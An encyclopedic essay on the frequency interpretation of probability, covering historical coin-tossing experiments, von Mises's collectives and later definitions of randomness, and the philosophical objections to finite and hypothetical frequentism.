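# The frequency definition of probability: repeatable trials, measurement error and single events

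## What the frequency account says

Frequentism is the view that the probability of an outcome is the fraction of trials in which it occurs. On this view, "the probability of heads is one half" describes a series of tosses, much as an average height describes a group of people. It does not describe any single toss or what anybody expects. The view took shape in the nineteenth century, and many scientists and statisticians still take it for granted. Philosophers continue to dispute it, partly because "the fraction of trials" can mean either the fraction in a series that somebody has carried out or the fraction that an endless series would approach.

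A coin supplies the vocabulary. A *trial* is one run of an experiment that someone can repeat under the same conditions, here a single toss. Each trial ends in one of several *outcomes*, heads or tails. The *relative frequency* of an outcome is the number of trials with that outcome divided by the number of trials, so if $k$ of the first $n$ tosses land heads, the relative frequency of heads is

$$f_n = \frac{k}{n}.$$

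Macmillan's *Randomness*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, plots two runs of 5,000 coin tosses. One begins with tails, heads, tails, tails, so $f_n$, the fraction of heads, goes from 0 to 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4. The other begins with five heads, so its fraction stays at 1 until the sixth toss. After several thousand tosses, both fractions are close to one half.

### The long runs of coin tosses

That settling is the fact on which the whole account rests, and several people have gone to absurd lengths to observe it.

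The French naturalist Buffon published the earliest such experiment in 1777, though his aim was to put a price on a gamble. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and collects one écu if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. In theory the average winnings are infinite. Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, and the winnings came to 10,057 écus, or about five a game (translated in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*).

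Buffon reported his results in games and écus. In *Buffon's Experiment*, an extract from a book of 1837, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson worked out the number of tosses from the lengths of the games. The translation prints 1,060 games that ended on the first toss, but with that figure the games add up to only 2,047. Poisson used 1,061, which restores both the 2,048 games and the 10,057 écus. Adding the 494 games of two tosses, 232 of three, and so on up to six of nine gives 4,040 tosses with 2,048 heads, a relative frequency of 0.5069. Retellings in which Buffon simply tossed a coin 4,040 times omit that every game stopped at heads, so the number of heads was fixed from the start and chance decided the number of tosses.

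A frequency needs a *reference class*, the group of cases in which one counts it. In the same figures, the fraction of heads is 0.507 among all 4,040 tosses but 0.518 (1,061 in 2,048) among the tosses that opened a game.

The statistician Karl Pearson spent the summer of 1892 tossing a shilling, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *The Perfect Bet* (2016), an extract from a book by Adam Kucharski. Pearson's 1894 essay, excerpted in the collection of quotations *Karl Pearson*, mentions 25,000 tosses in all and compares a set of 24,000 with roulette. Textbooks report 12,012 heads in 24,000 tosses, a fraction of 0.5005. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) gives 12,012 as the number of tails, which would make the fraction of heads 0.4995, still close to one half.

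The best record of the settling itself is John Kerrich's. Kerrich, a South African mathematician, was visiting Copenhagen when Germany invaded Denmark in 1940, and passed part of an internment of several years by tossing a coin 10,000 times. The blog post *graphs of day 24* (2012) reproduces the running count, from which these rows come:

| Tosses | Heads | Relative frequency of heads | Heads above or below half |
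|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.400 | −1 |
| 100 | 44 | 0.440 | −6 |
| 500 | 255 | 0.510 | +5 |
| 1,000 | 502 | 0.502 | +2 |
| 5,000 | 2,533 | 0.5066 | +33 |
| 10,000 | 5,067 | 0.5067 | +67 |

The last two columns behave differently, though people often confuse them. The fraction of heads settles near one half, and every entry in Kerrich's record from 1,000 tosses onwards lies between 0.501 and 0.508. The number of heads drifts away from half the number of tosses, and nothing in the coin corrects the difference. The fraction is still near one half at the end because a surplus of 67 heads is small compared with 10,000 tosses. It does not approach one half steadily, since it was closer at 1,000 tosses than at 10,000.

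Bartoš and colleagues have since run a much larger experiment. Forty-eight people flipped coins of 44 currencies and denominations a total of 350,757 times, recording themselves on video, and the estimated probability of heads was 0.500.

A fraction near one half does not prove that chance produced it. Pearson went on from shillings to the roulette results that a Monaco newspaper printed every week, and found 8,053 reds in 16,019 spins, an unremarkable 50.3 per cent. But the colours alternated far too often, with too few runs of two or three of the same colour, and Pearson concluded that roulette was not a game of chance. According to Kucharski, the newspaper's reporters had invented the numbers because that was easier than watching the tables. In the printed results, black made up more than half of the spins that followed a red, which should not happen with a fair wheel.

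### From counting cases to counting trials

Before frequentism, the standard definition of probability was what philosophers now call the classical interpretation. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known version in 1814. It defines an event's probability as the number of equally possible cases in which the event occurs, divided by the total number of equally possible cases. A die has six faces, three of them even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. The definition works well for dice and cards, whose makers take care to make the cases alike, and it requires no trials.

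The problem is the word "equally". Kerrich also tossed a wooden disk with lead on one side, and it landed wooden side up 679 times in 1,000. Counting the two cases, as with a coin, gives one half. The two cases are not equally possible here, but it is hard to say what that means except that they are not equally probable, which makes the definition circular. Laplace's defenders answer that cases are "equally possible" when we have no reason to favour one over another. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), doubts that this avoids the circularity. Somebody has to judge that the evidence is balanced, and that looks like a judgement of probability.

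Frequentists keep the classical ratio but count the outcomes that did occur, or would occur, in repeated trials instead of equally possible cases. They can therefore estimate probabilities for a lead-backed disk the same way as for a coin, by tossing it repeatedly. They can also use observed frequencies for the sex of newborn children or the length of human lives, where no one can list equally possible cases.

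The Cambridge logician John Venn gave the frequency view its fullest early statement in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), where he had in mind "moral and social science" as well as games. Writing about the proportion of boys and girls among births, he concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". He wrote that the alternative view, that probability is a science of the laws of belief, "seems to break down at every point" (quoted in Hájek 2023, *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*).

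The account has two versions, and much of the argument about frequentism turns on which of them is under discussion.

- **Finite frequentism:** the probability of an outcome is its relative frequency in an actual, finite series or group of trials.
- **Hypothetical frequentism:** the probability of an outcome is the limit that its relative frequency would approach if the trials went on for ever under the same conditions, or $P = \lim_{n\to\infty} f_n$.

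Kerrich's coin landed heads in 5,067 of 10,000 tosses. For a finite frequentist who counts only those tosses, the probability of heads was exactly 0.5067, and there is nothing more to find out. A hypothetical frequentist treats 0.5067 as evidence about the probability, which may well be 0.5.

Venn's remark about births is plain finite frequentism, but he also considered infinite series, an idea that two German-speaking writers developed in the twentieth century. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach restricted the account to series whose relative frequency has a limit. The mathematician and engineer Richard von Mises added a condition on order, of the kind that Monaco's reporters failed to meet. In his idealised endless series, which he called a collective, no rule for picking trials before their outcomes are known can change the limiting frequency.

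Students usually learn a definition somewhere in between. In Macmillan, the probability of an outcome is the proportion of times it would occur in "a very long series of repetitions". The word "would" makes the series hypothetical, and "very long" implies that it is finite. This is a sensible compromise for a classroom, but it leaves the probability slightly vague because two very long series can give different proportions.

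### The axioms and the rival accounts

Mathematicians don't need any of these definitions. In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov reduced the theory of probability to a few rules, or axioms. No probability is less than 0. The probability that some possible outcome occurs is 1. If two outcomes cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. For a fair die, the probability of a 1 or a 2 is therefore 1/6 + 1/6. Kolmogorov also extended this addition rule to infinite lists of outcomes.

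Relative frequencies in a finite series automatically obey the basic rules of probability. A count cannot be negative, and Kerrich's 5,067 heads and 4,933 tails make up all 10,000 tosses, so their fractions add to 1. But limiting frequencies can violate countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive outcomes.

Quantities that aren't probabilities can also obey the axioms. For example, the weights of the slices of a loaf, each divided by the weight of the whole loaf, obey them. The axioms also don't determine the initial probabilities, since a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads satisfies them as well as a fair one does. Hájek therefore begins with three tests that the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1966. A definition of probability should make the axioms true, allow us, at least in principle, to find out what the probabilities are, and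 explain why probability is useful as a guide to life. Finite frequentism does very well on the second test, because we can count the outcomes. Hypothetical frequentism does badly on it, because nobody can observe the whole of an endless series.

One of two rival accounts, held by many philosophers and statisticians, including Bayesians, is that probability is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the axioms, a rational person's confidence in one claim must then fit with their confidence in others.

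The other rival account defines probability as a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Karl Popper proposed it in the 1950s. Like frequentism, it treats probabilities as features of the world, but it explains frequencies as results of the tendency.

Poisson's analysis of Buffon's game shows how similar these accounts can be in practice. Poisson thought the chance of heads depended on the coin's physical constitution and could not be calculated by mechanics, so he estimated it from the ratio of heads to tosses in a long run. He then used the ratio to predict how many games should have ended on each toss. For the first three tosses he predicted 1,038, 512 and 252 games, and the actual counts were 1,061, 494 and 232. A frequentist could accept every step of this. But Poisson took the ratio to approximate a chance that was distinct from it, and he also described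 the ratio as a "reason to believe" that the next toss would land heads. A frequentist holds that once the series is long enough, or endless, the ratio is the probability itself.

### A definition and a set of methods

The word "frequentist" also names a school of statistics, and people often confuse the two uses. In philosophy, frequentism is a thesis about what probability is. Frequentist statistics is a collection of methods, including significance tests and confidence intervals, whose users judge a procedure by how often it would mislead them in repeated use.

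A significance test is a rule for rejecting a hypothesis when the data fit it badly enough. Rejecting a hypothesis that is true is called a Type I error. Researchers usually choose a rule for which the probability of this error, when the hypothesis is true, is 5 per cent. Macmillan treats that 5 per cent as a characteristic of the procedure, just as a probability of one half for heads is a characteristic of a fair coin.

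People can use frequentist methods without defining probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks probabilities are propensities or degrees of belief can also want a test that seldom gives a wrong result. Bartoš and colleagues ran their main analyses by Bayesian methods, starting from explicit assumptions about how large any bias was likely to be, and repeated them with frequentist methods in an appendix. The conclusions agreed in substance, as they were almost certain to with 350,757 flips. The choice of method tends to matter when samples are small.

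People who use frequentist methods also do not always follow the definition strictly. Macmillan says that probability describes only what happens in the long run, and soon afterwards that a researcher who performs one test is "much less likely than not" to make a Type I error. Most people would accept both statements, but a strict frequentist can accept the second only as a remark about many tests, because one test has no long run.

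The definition leaves several questions open. Nobody can toss a coin for ever, so it is unclear what fixes the value that the fraction would approach, or whether there must be one. Kerrich's 5,067 heads could easily have come from a fair coin or from one whose probability of heads is 0.51, so a finite run leaves an error to measure. The phrase "the same conditions" is also vague. In the flips that Bartoš and colleagues collected, the coin landed on the side it started from 50.8 per cent of the time, so a toss that starts heads up and one that starts tails up are not quite the same experiment. Some events happen only once. Before the 2020 American presidential election, many people would have given each candidate a probability somewhere between 0 and 1, but the election took place once, and the frequency in a single trial can only be 0 or 1.

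## The observed fraction and the limiting fraction

Finite frequentism's main attraction is that anyone who doubts a probability can check it by recounting. The view uses only the tosses that took place, and their order doesn't matter, so shuffling Kerrich's record doesn't change the fraction of heads. Finite frequencies even obey the addition rule extended to infinite lists of outcomes, because only finitely many outcomes can occur in a finite series and the rest contribute 0.

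Hájek has published thirty arguments against frequentism, fifteen against each version. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, quotes Hájek's description of the finite version as "good methodology, bad analysis". He means that counting outcomes is a good way to estimate a probability but doesn't define it.

### Where a finite count goes wrong

The observed fraction in a series of $n$ trials can only be $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. If a coin's probability of heads is defined as the fraction of heads among all its tosses, then a coin tossed 10,001 times in its life cannot be fair, however well made, because half of an odd number is not a whole number. A fraction of exactly one half is possible after a million tosses, but a fair coin has only about one chance in 1,250 of landing heads exactly 500,000 times, so nearly every coin tossed a million times would be slightly biased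 under this definition.

With a million trials, the possible fractions are only a millionth apart, but some probabilities in physics are irrational numbers, which no fraction of a finite number of trials can equal. For example, half of a sample of radium decays in about 1,600 years, and the probability that a given atom decays in half that time is $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.29289. A finite frequentist can reasonably say that this number is a convenient approximation to some fraction with a very large denominator, but that gives up the claim that the probability and the fraction are the same thing.

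Short series are a worse problem because they can mislead. A fair coin sometimes lands heads nine times in ten. If those are its only tosses, the finite frequentist must say that the probability of heads was 0.9, and so cannot call the result misleading. Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the observed fraction to a thermometer, which we expect to give a wrong temperature now and then. One can propose a longer series or include tosses of similar coins, but then somebody has to decide which coins are similar, and if nobody tosses the coin again, the longer series does not exist.

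On this view, a coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads, even though it has a diameter whether or not anyone measures it. A finite frequentist could reply that a probability is more like a footballer's scoring average than a diameter, and a footballer who has never played has no scoring average. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't help a casino that wants to know the chances on a new roulette wheel before the first spin.

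The observed fraction also depends on what counts as a trial. A thousand coin tosses can be treated as a thousand trials, or as one trial of the experiment "toss the coin a thousand times". In the second case, the exact sequence of heads and tails that came up has a frequency of one in one, but this does not mean it was certain to occur.

Finally, the definition yields probabilities where there seem to be none. Hájek considers a group consisting of himself, the Eiffel Tower, the southernmost sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach, and Mount Everest. Half of the group is under seven feet tall, but it is odd to call that fraction anybody's probability of being that short, and adding Mont Blanc would change it to two fifths. A finite frequentist needs some way to distinguish classes that support probabilities from arbitrary lists, and the definition does not provide one.

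### Von Mises's collective

Partly to escape results like these, some frequentists turned to infinite sequences. Von Mises developed the idea most fully, beginning in 1919. In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he described probability theory as a science of "mass phenomena and repetitive events", mathematical in the way that geometry and the theory of electricity are. Its basic object is the collective, an infinite sequence of results $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ that satisfies two axioms.

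The first, the *axiom of convergence*, is that the relative frequency of every outcome has a limit. If $f_n(A)$ is the fraction of the first $n$ trials that end in outcome $A$, then for any band around the limit, however narrow, there is a trial after which $f_n(A)$ stays inside the band. The limit is the probability of $A$ in that collective.

Such limits inherit the elementary rules of probability from the finite fractions. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen, for example, their fractions add up at every stage, so the limits do too:

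$$P(A \text{ or } B) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\bigl(f_n(A) + f_n(B)\bigr) = P(A) + P(B).$$

Convergence alone admits series that no one would attribute to chance. Take a coin that lands

$$\text{H H T H H T H H T} \dots$$

and continues in the same way for ever. The fraction of heads runs 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 2/3, 5/7, and so on, and it settles on 2/3. But a gambler who noticed the pattern could bet on tails at every third toss, on heads at the others, and never lose. With a coin or a roulette wheel nobody has found a way to do this.

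Von Mises's second axiom, the *axiom of randomness*, excludes such series using what he called a place selection. A place selection is a rule for deciding whether to keep or skip each trial in a series. The rule may use the trial's number and the results of all earlier trials, but not the result of that trial or any later one. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive, reproduces some simple examples, such as keeping every second trial, those whose number is prime, or those that follow three successes in a row. "Keep every toss that lands heads" is not a place selection, and a gambler could not use it, because bets must be placed before the result of the toss is known.

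The axiom then requires any endless series of trials picked out by a place selection to have the same limiting frequencies as the whole series. The series HHTHHT... fails because the rule "keep every third toss" picks out only tails, so the frequency of heads falls from 2/3 to 0. The rule "keep the toss after two heads in a row" also picks out only tails, and somebody could follow it without noticing that the pattern repeats every three tosses. The Monaco newspaper's roulette results fail similarly on the rule "keep the spin after a red".

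Randomness also justifies multiplying probabilities. Suppose heads has the limiting frequency $p$ in a collective. The first $n$ tosses contain about $pn$ heads. Choosing each toss that follows a head is a place selection, so about a fraction $p$ of the chosen tosses are heads too. That gives about $p^2 n$ cases of two heads in a row, so the probability of two heads in a row is $p^2$. The repeating series HHTHHT... lacks this randomness. Its successive pairs are HH, HT, TH, repeated in that order, so two heads in a row have a frequency of 1/3, whereas $p^2$ would be 4/9.

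Von Mises gave a less familiar example. Two people play a game repeatedly, and the first player wins each game with probability $p$. They group the games into sets of three, and whoever wins at least two games takes the set. The first player wins all three games with probability $p^3$ and exactly two with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, so the probability of winning a set is the sum of these, which is 0.648 when $p = 0.6$. In practice, the players would skip the third game once one of them had won the first two. The next set would start a game early, and from then on the sets would consist of different games. Everybody expects the first player to still win 64.8 per cent of sets, but this has to be proved, and the proof needs place selections that take account of where each set stopped.

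Kolmogorov's axioms lead to the same answer if we assume that the games are independent, so von Mises went too far in claiming that no other approach to probability could handle this problem. But independence is an extra assumption, which Kolmogorov introduced by a separate definition. Von Mises was right that the problem can't be solved without some assumption of disorder, and he put his into the definition of probability itself.

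*Roots of Randomness*, in a study of von Mises's theory, gives his slogan as "Erst das Kollektiv, dann die Wahrscheinlichkeit" (first the collective, then the probability). In a series that has limits but lacks randomness, such as HHTHHT..., he preferred to call the limiting frequency a "chance". However, his definition counts an endless run of heads as a collective, though hardly anyone would call it random. The run satisfies both axioms because every selection from it contains only heads.

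### Which rules count

Von Mises did not say precisely which rules he meant, and his critics attacked this omission. In any series with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, the heads fall on some list of tosses, say 2, 3, 7, 12 and so on. The rule "Keep tosses 2, 3, 7, 12, ..." mentions no results, yet it picks out only heads. Nobody could know the rule in advance, but a mathematician who counts any list of numbers as a rule, whether or not anyone could write it down, has to admit this one. On that reading, no series in which both outcomes keep occurring is a collective, which leaves the theory empty.

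The statistician Abraham Wald showed in a 1938 paper that the trouble disappears if the permitted rules form a countable set, meaning that they can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even if the numbering never ends. For any probabilities assigned to a finite set of outcomes, there are then collectives that have those limiting frequencies and keep them under every permitted rule. There are as many such collectives as there are points on a line.

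Ordinary probability theory gives the easiest way to see why this is plausible. For a fair coin, the set of series whose frequency a given rule would change has probability zero. A countable sum of zeros is still zero, so nearly all series keep their frequency under every rule on the list. A frequentist cannot base the definition of probability on this argument, because it already uses probabilities. Von Mises relied instead on results by Wald and the mathematician Arthur Copeland, which guarantee that there is a series whose terms one could specify number by number. He argued that any one calculation uses only countably many selections, so one could carry it out entirely on such a series without contradiction.

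Wald's theorem leaves open which countable set of place selections to choose. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940), the logician Alonzo Church started from von Mises's collective and defined a place selection as a rule that can be calculated by a definite procedure, in modern terms one that a computer could follow. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many, and Wald's theorem applies. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) credits Church with the first precise definition of a random sequence.

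Church's definition excludes some sequences that look random. If we replace each odd decimal digit of π with heads and each even digit with tails, the result looks like the record of a fair coin and passes the usual statistical tests. But a program can compute the digits, so it can also work out in advance which places will hold heads and select only those. The sequence is therefore not a collective in Church's sense.

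In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville found a defect that Church's repair does not remove. For any countable set of selection rules, he constructed a collective for a fair coin in which the fraction of heads tends to one half and no permitted selection changes that limit, but after some point heads is never behind tails. Real coins don't behave like that. In Kerrich's experiment, heads was behind after 10 and after 100 tosses and ahead after 500, and probability theory predicts that with a fair coin the lead will keep changing hands forever.

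Steeger explains the defect in terms of gambling. Someone who bets on heads at every toss of Ville's series is sure to be ahead at some point and can then walk away. This is also practically certain with an ordinary fair coin, if the gambler can afford to wait. With Ville's series, however, the gambler needs only a limited amount of money, because heads never falls behind once it has taken the lead, so the total loss can never exceed a fixed amount. Church's rules can be used to show that the lead must eventually grow beyond any bound. If it kept returning to some lowest level, say three, then from some point on every toss made at that level would have to land heads, since a tail would take the lead lower. "Keep the tosses made when the lead is three" would then be a computable rule that from then on picks out only heads. But the lead grows more slowly than the number of tosses, so the fraction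 of heads can still settle on one half.

A place selection only lets a gambler choose when to bet, so Ville let the gambler vary the stake as well. A martingale, in this sense, is the record of the gambler's capital from one toss to the next under a betting strategy with fair odds. A series is suspect if the gambler makes a fortune on it under some permitted martingale. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) describes how Ville introduced martingales into mathematics to improve on the collective.

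The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a different definition in 1966. It tests a series against a sequence of increasingly unlikely descriptions, the nth having probability at most 1/2ⁿ. For a fair coin, the descriptions might be that the series begins with one head (probability 1/2), two heads (1/4), three heads (1/8), and so on. A series that fits every description fails the test, and here only the endless run of heads does. A series is random in Martin-Löf's sense if it passes every test of this kind that a program could generate. Ville's series fail because series in which one side keeps the lead for ever together have probability zero, and a computable test can detect them.

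This definition is now standard, but it cannot be used to define probability, because its tests already contain probabilities. Martin-Löf starts with the probability of heads and uses it to define a random series, which reverses von Mises's slogan. Von Mises had objected in 1940 to any foundation of that sort. He argued that anyone who says that all the exceptions together have probability zero must first have chosen one of countless ways of assigning probabilities to series. If we record rolls of a die by writing 1 for a six and 0 for anything else, the most common assignment, which treats 0 and 1 alike, makes it almost certain that the limiting frequency of sixes is one half. Getting 1/6 requires an assignment that already gives a six probability 1/6.

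Most probabilists had turned to Kolmogorov's axioms before Ville's objection. *Roots of Randomness* dates the defeat of von Mises's theory to a 1937 conference in Geneva, where the mathematician Maurice Fréchet set out the objections at length. The same work argues that the critics were mistaken, or else judged the theory by assumptions that von Mises did not share. For a strict frequentist, an event with probability zero can still happen. If heads comes up more and more rarely, its frequency can approach 0 even though it never stops coming up. Ville's series belong to a set of probability zero, but on von Mises's view that is no reason to rule them out.

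That defence works for the definition, but less well for von Mises's justification of the randomness axiom. He said experience shows that gambling systems are impossible, yet a gambling system beats Ville's series even though they satisfy the axiom. Randomness may not be a single property. Terwijn argues that no absolute notion of it can exist, and that a series is random only with respect to a specified class of rules or descriptions. This is awkward for a frequentist, because the probability would then depend on which class somebody had picked. One solution, which Steeger adopts, is to drop the randomness axiom and keep the limit.

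### Rearranging the tosses and extending the record

The limiting fraction has difficulties that would remain even if everyone agreed about randomness. Hájek's second set of fifteen arguments is largely about them.

A limiting frequency can depend on the order in which the trials are listed. Suppose heads has a limiting frequency of one half in an endless series of tosses. The same tosses can be relisted as the first three heads, then the first tail, then the next three heads, then the next tail, and so on. Because neither heads nor tails ever runs out, every toss appears exactly once in the new list, but the fraction of heads now tends to 3/4. Mixing heads and tails in other proportions can make the fraction tend to any value between 0 and 1. Hájek does this with the whole numbers. Half of them seem to be even, yet in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4, ... the even numbers have a limiting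 frequency of 1/4.

Rearranging a finite series does not change its overall fraction. If we rearrange Kerrich's record in the same way, the fraction of heads stays close to three quarters for 6,756 tosses, until the 5,067 heads are used up. The remaining 3,244 tails then bring it down to 0.5067.

Time order is not the only natural order in which to list tosses. Hájek imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shunts back and forth along an east–west track. Listing the tosses from west to east is as natural as listing them from first to last, and could give a different limit. Von Mises has a partial answer, because for him a probability belongs to a particular collective, and two orders make two series. That is consistent, but a person who asks for the probability of heads on the train is not asking about an order.

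A related worry for hypothetical frequentists, who define probability as the limiting frequency, is that no actual evidence, taken alone, has any bearing on that limit. If Kerrich had gone on tossing forever, the limiting frequency of heads would have been 0 with only tails after the ten-thousandth toss, and 1 with only heads. Any finite beginning is compatible with any limit, because a fixed number of early tosses makes less and less difference as the series grows.

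Steeger replies that the same is true of velocity. A car's velocity at an instant is also a limit, of distance over time as the interval shrinks to zero, and no one has ever measured an interval of zero length. People measure short distances and short times and treat the limit as a good description of what they found. Hájek holds that one can know a velocity "well enough" in this way but not a limiting frequency. That distinction has some merit, because we have strong grounds for thinking that cars don't change speed wildly between two close readings. The frequentist needs a similar assumption, that the coin and the way it is tossed stay the same, and the ten thousand tosses cannot establish it for the future. If we grant the assumption, though, the tosses are evidence of the limiting frequency, and statisticians can work out how strong that evidence is.

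There may also be no limit. Hájek imagines a fair coin that lands HT, then HHTT, then HHHHTTTT, with the runs doubling in length each time. The fraction of heads is one half at the end of every block, but it rises in the middle of each block, to peaks that approach 2/3, so it never settles. A fair coin could also land heads every time, which would make the limit 1. Hájek argues that no law forbids either series and that the coin would still be fair, so its probability of heads cannot be the limit.

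In *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, a blog post that answers some of the objections and concedes the rest, Pruss (2012) suggests that the frequentist can accept both cases because they occur only with probability zero. But if that probability is also a limiting frequency, it refers to an endless series of endless series, and the same question arises again. Von Mises would have answered differently. He assumed that actual dice have limiting frequencies and did not try to prove it. On his view, this assumption should be judged, like those of mechanics, by whether the theory describes what people observe.

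### Adding up infinitely many zeros

Hájek's most technical objection concerns countable additivity, the addition rule for infinite lists. The standard example of a violation is short. Imagine an experiment whose outcome is a whole number, and suppose that the successive results are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, each number coming up once. The fraction of trials that gave the number 7 is 1/7 after seven trials, 1/100 after a hundred, and $1/n$ after $n$. Its limit is 0. The same goes for every other number. But every trial gives some whole number, so the outcome "a whole number" has frequency 1 throughout. Countable additivity would then require

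$$0 + 0 + 0 + \dots = 1.$$

If every trial gives a different outcome, then after $n$ trials each observed outcome has a fraction of $1/n$, and these fractions add up to 1. As $n$ grows, each outcome's fraction tends to 0, so the limiting fractions add up to 0. Finite frequentism avoids this problem because it uses only the observed fractions.

Limits can also fail to exist for combinations of outcomes. Suppose two coins are tossed side by side repeatedly. The first alternates between heads and tails. The second copies the first for one pair of tosses, does the opposite for the next two pairs, copies it for the next four, and so on, with each stretch twice as long as the last. Each coin lands heads once in every pair of tosses, so each has a limiting frequency of one half. But both land heads together only during the copying stretches, and the fraction of double heads keeps swinging between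 about 1/6 and 1/3. So "both land heads" has no probability under the frequency definition, even though "the first lands heads" and "the second lands heads" each have one. Von Mises guarded against cases like this by multiplying the probabilities of two collectives only after showing that they were what he called combinable. Hájek objects that Kolmogorov's theory doesn't need this extra condition.

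Pruss accepts that Hájek's arguments against ordinary hypothetical frequentism are strong, apart from one about infinitely small probabilities, and proposes a version that meets the axioms. It starts with an endless series of numbers, such as the points where darts land on a line, and considers only how often the results fall within intervals, say between 0.2 and 0.3. If a probability distribution obeys all of Kolmogorov's axioms and gives every interval a probability equal to its limiting frequency, the series defines that distribution. There can be at most one, because two distributions that agree on all intervals agree everywhere. If the trials are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they do not influence each other and have the same probability distribution, the series will with probability one define the distribution it came from.

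In the example of the whole numbers, this definition gives no probabilities. Every interval of finite length has frequency 0, the whole line has frequency 1, and no distribution that obeys the axioms can match both. That seems sensible, since it is hard to say what it would mean to pick a whole number with all of them equally likely. Pruss's argument does not help with the problem of order, however, because it guarantees one distribution for a series in a given order, and a rearranged series may define another.

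Pruss admits that the proposal's reliance on intervals is its big philosophical problem. Every dart hit the set of points where the darts landed, so that set has frequency 1. But the darts, though endless, hit only countably many points, and under a smooth distribution, such as the bell curve, any countable set has probability 0. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen drew attention to this mismatch in 1977. A frequentist who follows Pruss takes the frequencies of intervals to be probabilities and ignores the frequency of this set, and nothing in the idea of frequency explains the difference.

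Steeger would rather not require countable additivity, and Kolmogorov himself called requiring it arbitrary. The rule is equivalent to a continuity condition: if a sequence of outcomes grows towards a larger outcome, its probabilities must grow towards the probability of the larger one. Scientists usually want this condition because they expect nature to be continuous. They can restrict themselves to series that satisfy it when they want it, and drop it when they don't. This is a fair answer to anybody who asks frequentism to match scientific practice, but it doesn't answer Hájek's claim that an interpretation of Kolmogorov's axioms ought to make all of them true.

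### An endless series that nobody runs

Hypothetical frequentism defines the probability of heads as the limiting fraction of heads if a coin were tossed forever. No coin lasts forever, and Hájek finds the supposition "utterly bizarre". For the decay of radium, the definition would require infinitely many atoms, but the universe contains only about $10^{80}$. It is also unclear whether there is any fact about what would happen. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared asking how a toss nobody made would have landed to asking for the mass of the tenth planet. Finite frequentism appealed to people who want science to stay close to observation largely because it counted only what took place. Hypothetical frequentism loses this advantage by relying on an endless series.

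Von Mises answered the objection that actual series are finite by comparing the collective to the lines of geometry. Every straight line anyone draws has an end, but geometry needs endless lines to define parallels. In the same way, he held, the collective is a theoretical model of a long finite series. Hájek replies that von Mises explained the stability of actual frequencies by supposing that actual series are the beginnings of collectives, which we know is false because actual series stop. On a strict reading, von Mises's "probability of death" is meaningless for a million people as well as for one, since neither is a collective.

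Steeger thinks that von Mises chose the wrong kind of comparison, and borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science John Norton. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the thing being studied. An *idealisation* is a second thing, real or imaginary, that resembles the first. Physicists often take a limit to get an approximation, but this does not imply that the limit describes an infinite object.

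A sphere of radius $r$ has a surface area of $4\pi r^2$ and a volume of $4\pi r^3/3$, so the ratio of area to volume is $3/r$. As the sphere grows, the ratio tends to 0, which is a good approximation for a very large sphere, but there is no infinite sphere whose ratio is 0. If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into a longer and longer cigar, the ratio tends to $3\pi/4$, about 2.36. In this case there does seem to be an infinite limiting shape, an endless cylinder. But lengthening a cylinder of radius 1 also leads to an endless cylinder, and then the ratio tends to 2. The endless cylinder alone therefore doesn't determine a ratio, although each limit is an excellent approximation for the long finite shapes used to reach it.

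Physics has similar cases. Boltzmann's equation for how a thin gas evolves holds exactly only in the limit where the number of particles goes to infinity and their diameter goes to zero. But collisions between particles of zero diameter would have no definite outcome, so a gas that had reached the limit would not obey the equation. Physicists do not see this as a reason to stop using the equation for real gases.

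Steeger treats the endless series of tosses in the same way. The probability of an outcome in a finite class of trials is $p$ if $p$ is the limiting frequency in an endless series suited to that class and lies within a chosen tolerance of the relative frequency that occurs in the class. With a tolerance of 0.05, one half is a correct probability for Kerrich's coin, whose frequency was 0.5067. It might not be with a much smaller tolerance and very many flips. Steeger's example is a coin's slight tendency to land on the side it started from. Once the tolerance fell below 0.01 and the flips reached about a quarter of a million, this tendency would call for describing the outcomes as "same side" and "other side" instead. The following year, Bartoš and colleagues recorded more flips than that and found such a tendency.

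Several of Hájek's objections lose their force against this version. Rearranging an endless series can change its limit, but the series is only a device for stating a number, and the finite class it describes has no such problem. How an unmade toss would have landed doesn't matter either, because many endless series have a limit of one half, and any of them serves equally well whatever result it gives for that toss. Irrational probabilities are allowed, because the limit can be irrational even though a ratio of finite counts cannot be. Wald's theorem still guarantees that suitable series exist, and dropping the randomness axiom makes the arguments about place selection irrelevant.

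The drawback of Steeger's account is that it makes a probability an approximate description of something in the world rather than a thing in the world. A series with limits of 0.5001 and 0.4999 describes Kerrich's tosses as well as one with two limits of 0.5, so Steeger needs a convention to pick a single value, and must also choose the tolerance. A finite frequentist might say that this is finite frequentism with rounding, and it is not obvious how Steeger could reply, except that scientists do exactly this rounding.

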